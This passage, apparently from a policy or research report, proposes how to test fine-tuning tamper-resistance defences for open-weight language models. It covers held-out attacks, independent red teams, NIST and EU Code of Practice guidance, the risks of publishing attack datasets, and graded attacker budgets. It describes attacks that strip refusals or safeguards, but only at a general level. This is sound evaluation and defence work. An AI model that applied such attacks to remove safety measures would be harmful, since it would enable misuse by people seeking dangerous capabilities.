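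It can help to include a held-out attack, which somebody other than the defence's developer chooses and keeps private until the defence is final. The UK AI Security Institute did this with the prompt attack it contributed to Che's study. Suppose the strongest public attack brings the defended model to 0.25 and the held-out attack brings it to 0.60. If the undefended model reaches about 0.80 under both, the held-out attack isn't generally stronger, and the developer has probably fitted the defence to the public attacks. The tester can also hold back data, for instance by removing one category of harm from the developer's training set and using it only for the attack.

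Once a developer sees the result of a held-out attack and changes the defence, that attack becomes part of the known suite, and the next round of testing needs a new one. The attacks that TAR's developers used to improve their method also belong in the known suite.

An outside team goes further because it can study the defence and tailor an attack to it. NIST recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer, have relevant expertise and have no incentive to fail. They should get at least as much information as an attacker would, and the developer may need to waive terms of service and legal liability for them. If the team has less time or skill than a likely attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or breaking the task into easier parts.

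NIST also advises finding the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. To test a fine-tuning defence, the team could start as a customer of a fine-tuning service and move on to the weights only if that fails. An attack that works through the service would be a problem for both closed and open releases, while one that needs the weights might matter only for open releases.

### What official guidance asks for

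The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more explicit about tampering. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models, so it would probably not cover the 8-billion-parameter example. Developers who sign it agree to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. The robustness required depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Developers must also test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case for release relies on it.

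Several other provisions would support the kind of suite proposed here:

- Evaluators should at least match the ability of likely attackers to draw out dangerous capabilities, and fine-tuning is one of the methods the code names.
- They need enough compute for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that make a capability look weaker than it is.
- They should have access to gradients and internal activations where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards.
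- The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of the risks it covers.
- Developers must report how they ran each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs.

The code also requires independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions. But it doesn't specify how many settings or seeds an attacker should try, how many steps a fine-tuning attack should run, or how much general ability an attacked model may lose. A developer could run one short LoRA attack and claim to have tested the model under adversarial pressure. It is unclear whether regulators would accept that, because the code calls for state-of-the-art methods.

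CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories, to which it adds names as it confirms them, includes OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, but not Meta or the Chinese companies behind Qwen and Kimi. Most of the models in the experiments on language-model defences are Llama or Qwen models, whose developers have apparently not agreed to these tests.

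NIST's guidelines are voluntary too, and in January 2025 they were still a second public draft (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025). The draft recommends fine-tuning a model to bring out its full capabilities, and testing safeguards against people with access up to and including the weights. If developers use fewer resources than an attacker would, it asks them to account for that gap when they interpret the results. Like the European code, it doesn't prescribe particular attacks or budgets.

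### The risk of publishing attacks

A detailed suite could help attackers as well as testers. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that people could copy public attack code and harmful datasets and use them on undefended models. The danger depends on what the suite contains. Methods for removing refusals are already widely available, so including another well-known one adds little risk. A curated dataset on biological weapons would be much worse, because an attacker would otherwise have to spend money and expert time collecting it.

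The same paper suggests keeping sensitive datasets private, licensing them strictly, using data that is already public, or replacing the harmful task with a harmless one. MLAC's developers used a harmless task when they tried to stop a model from learning to identify gender. Anyone can repeat an experiment on a harmless task, but a defence that works there may not work on the harmful one. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of attack, their budgets and the results, run public tests on harmless tasks, and share the dangerous data only with vetted evaluators.

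Secrecy also prevents others from checking results that depend on a private attack. The European Commission's code has rules for outside evaluators who study a model after release, which are meant to balance secrecy with openness. Developers may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. They also may not train on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps to keep a held-out test useful.

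For a closed model, 30 business days may be enough to fix a weakness. The same period helps much less with open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. Outside teams should therefore finish their attacks before an open release, while the developer can still change the defence or withhold the weights.

### Budgets for an attacker without limits

A broad suite can test several attacker budgets and report the worst case for each. Some people object that broad suites set an impossible standard, because an attacker with unlimited data and compute can defeat any defence. That may well be true, but a suite doesn't have to include such an attacker. The following grades are again a proposal, with budgets based on the *Deep Ignorance* attacks.

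| Budget | Attacker | Allowance for each attack | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Honest user | One harmless run of about 1,000 steps at ordinary settings | About $10 |
| Low | One person with a rented processor | 5 trials of 1,000 steps | About $50 |
| Medium | Small skilled group | 40 trials of 10,000 steps | About $4,000 |
| High | About ten specialists working for several months | Whatever they choose | Within a total budget of €1 million |

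The highest grade borrows its group size and budget from the European code, which uses them to define the outsiders who might try to steal a model's weights. The code doesn't apply this definition to fine-tuning, but someone planning a serious misuse of an open-weight model could have similar resources. Few developers will be able to pay for a full test at this level, but those who can't can still report that they tested only up to the medium budget.

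Each budget should include every attack from the budgets below it. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of attacks allowed at three increasing budgets, then the true worst cases must satisfy

H*(A₁) ≤ H*(A₂) ≤ H*(A₃).

Comparing harm across budgets is an easy way to check the test itself. If a tester measures clearly less harm at a larger budget than at a smaller one, the larger search has missed an attack that the smaller search found.

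Graded results can also show that a defence is useful even if it fails against stronger attacks. For example, Booster on Qwen3-8B withstood Hossain's weak attack but not the strong one. Reporting both results would show this partial protection without implying that the model is ready for an open release.
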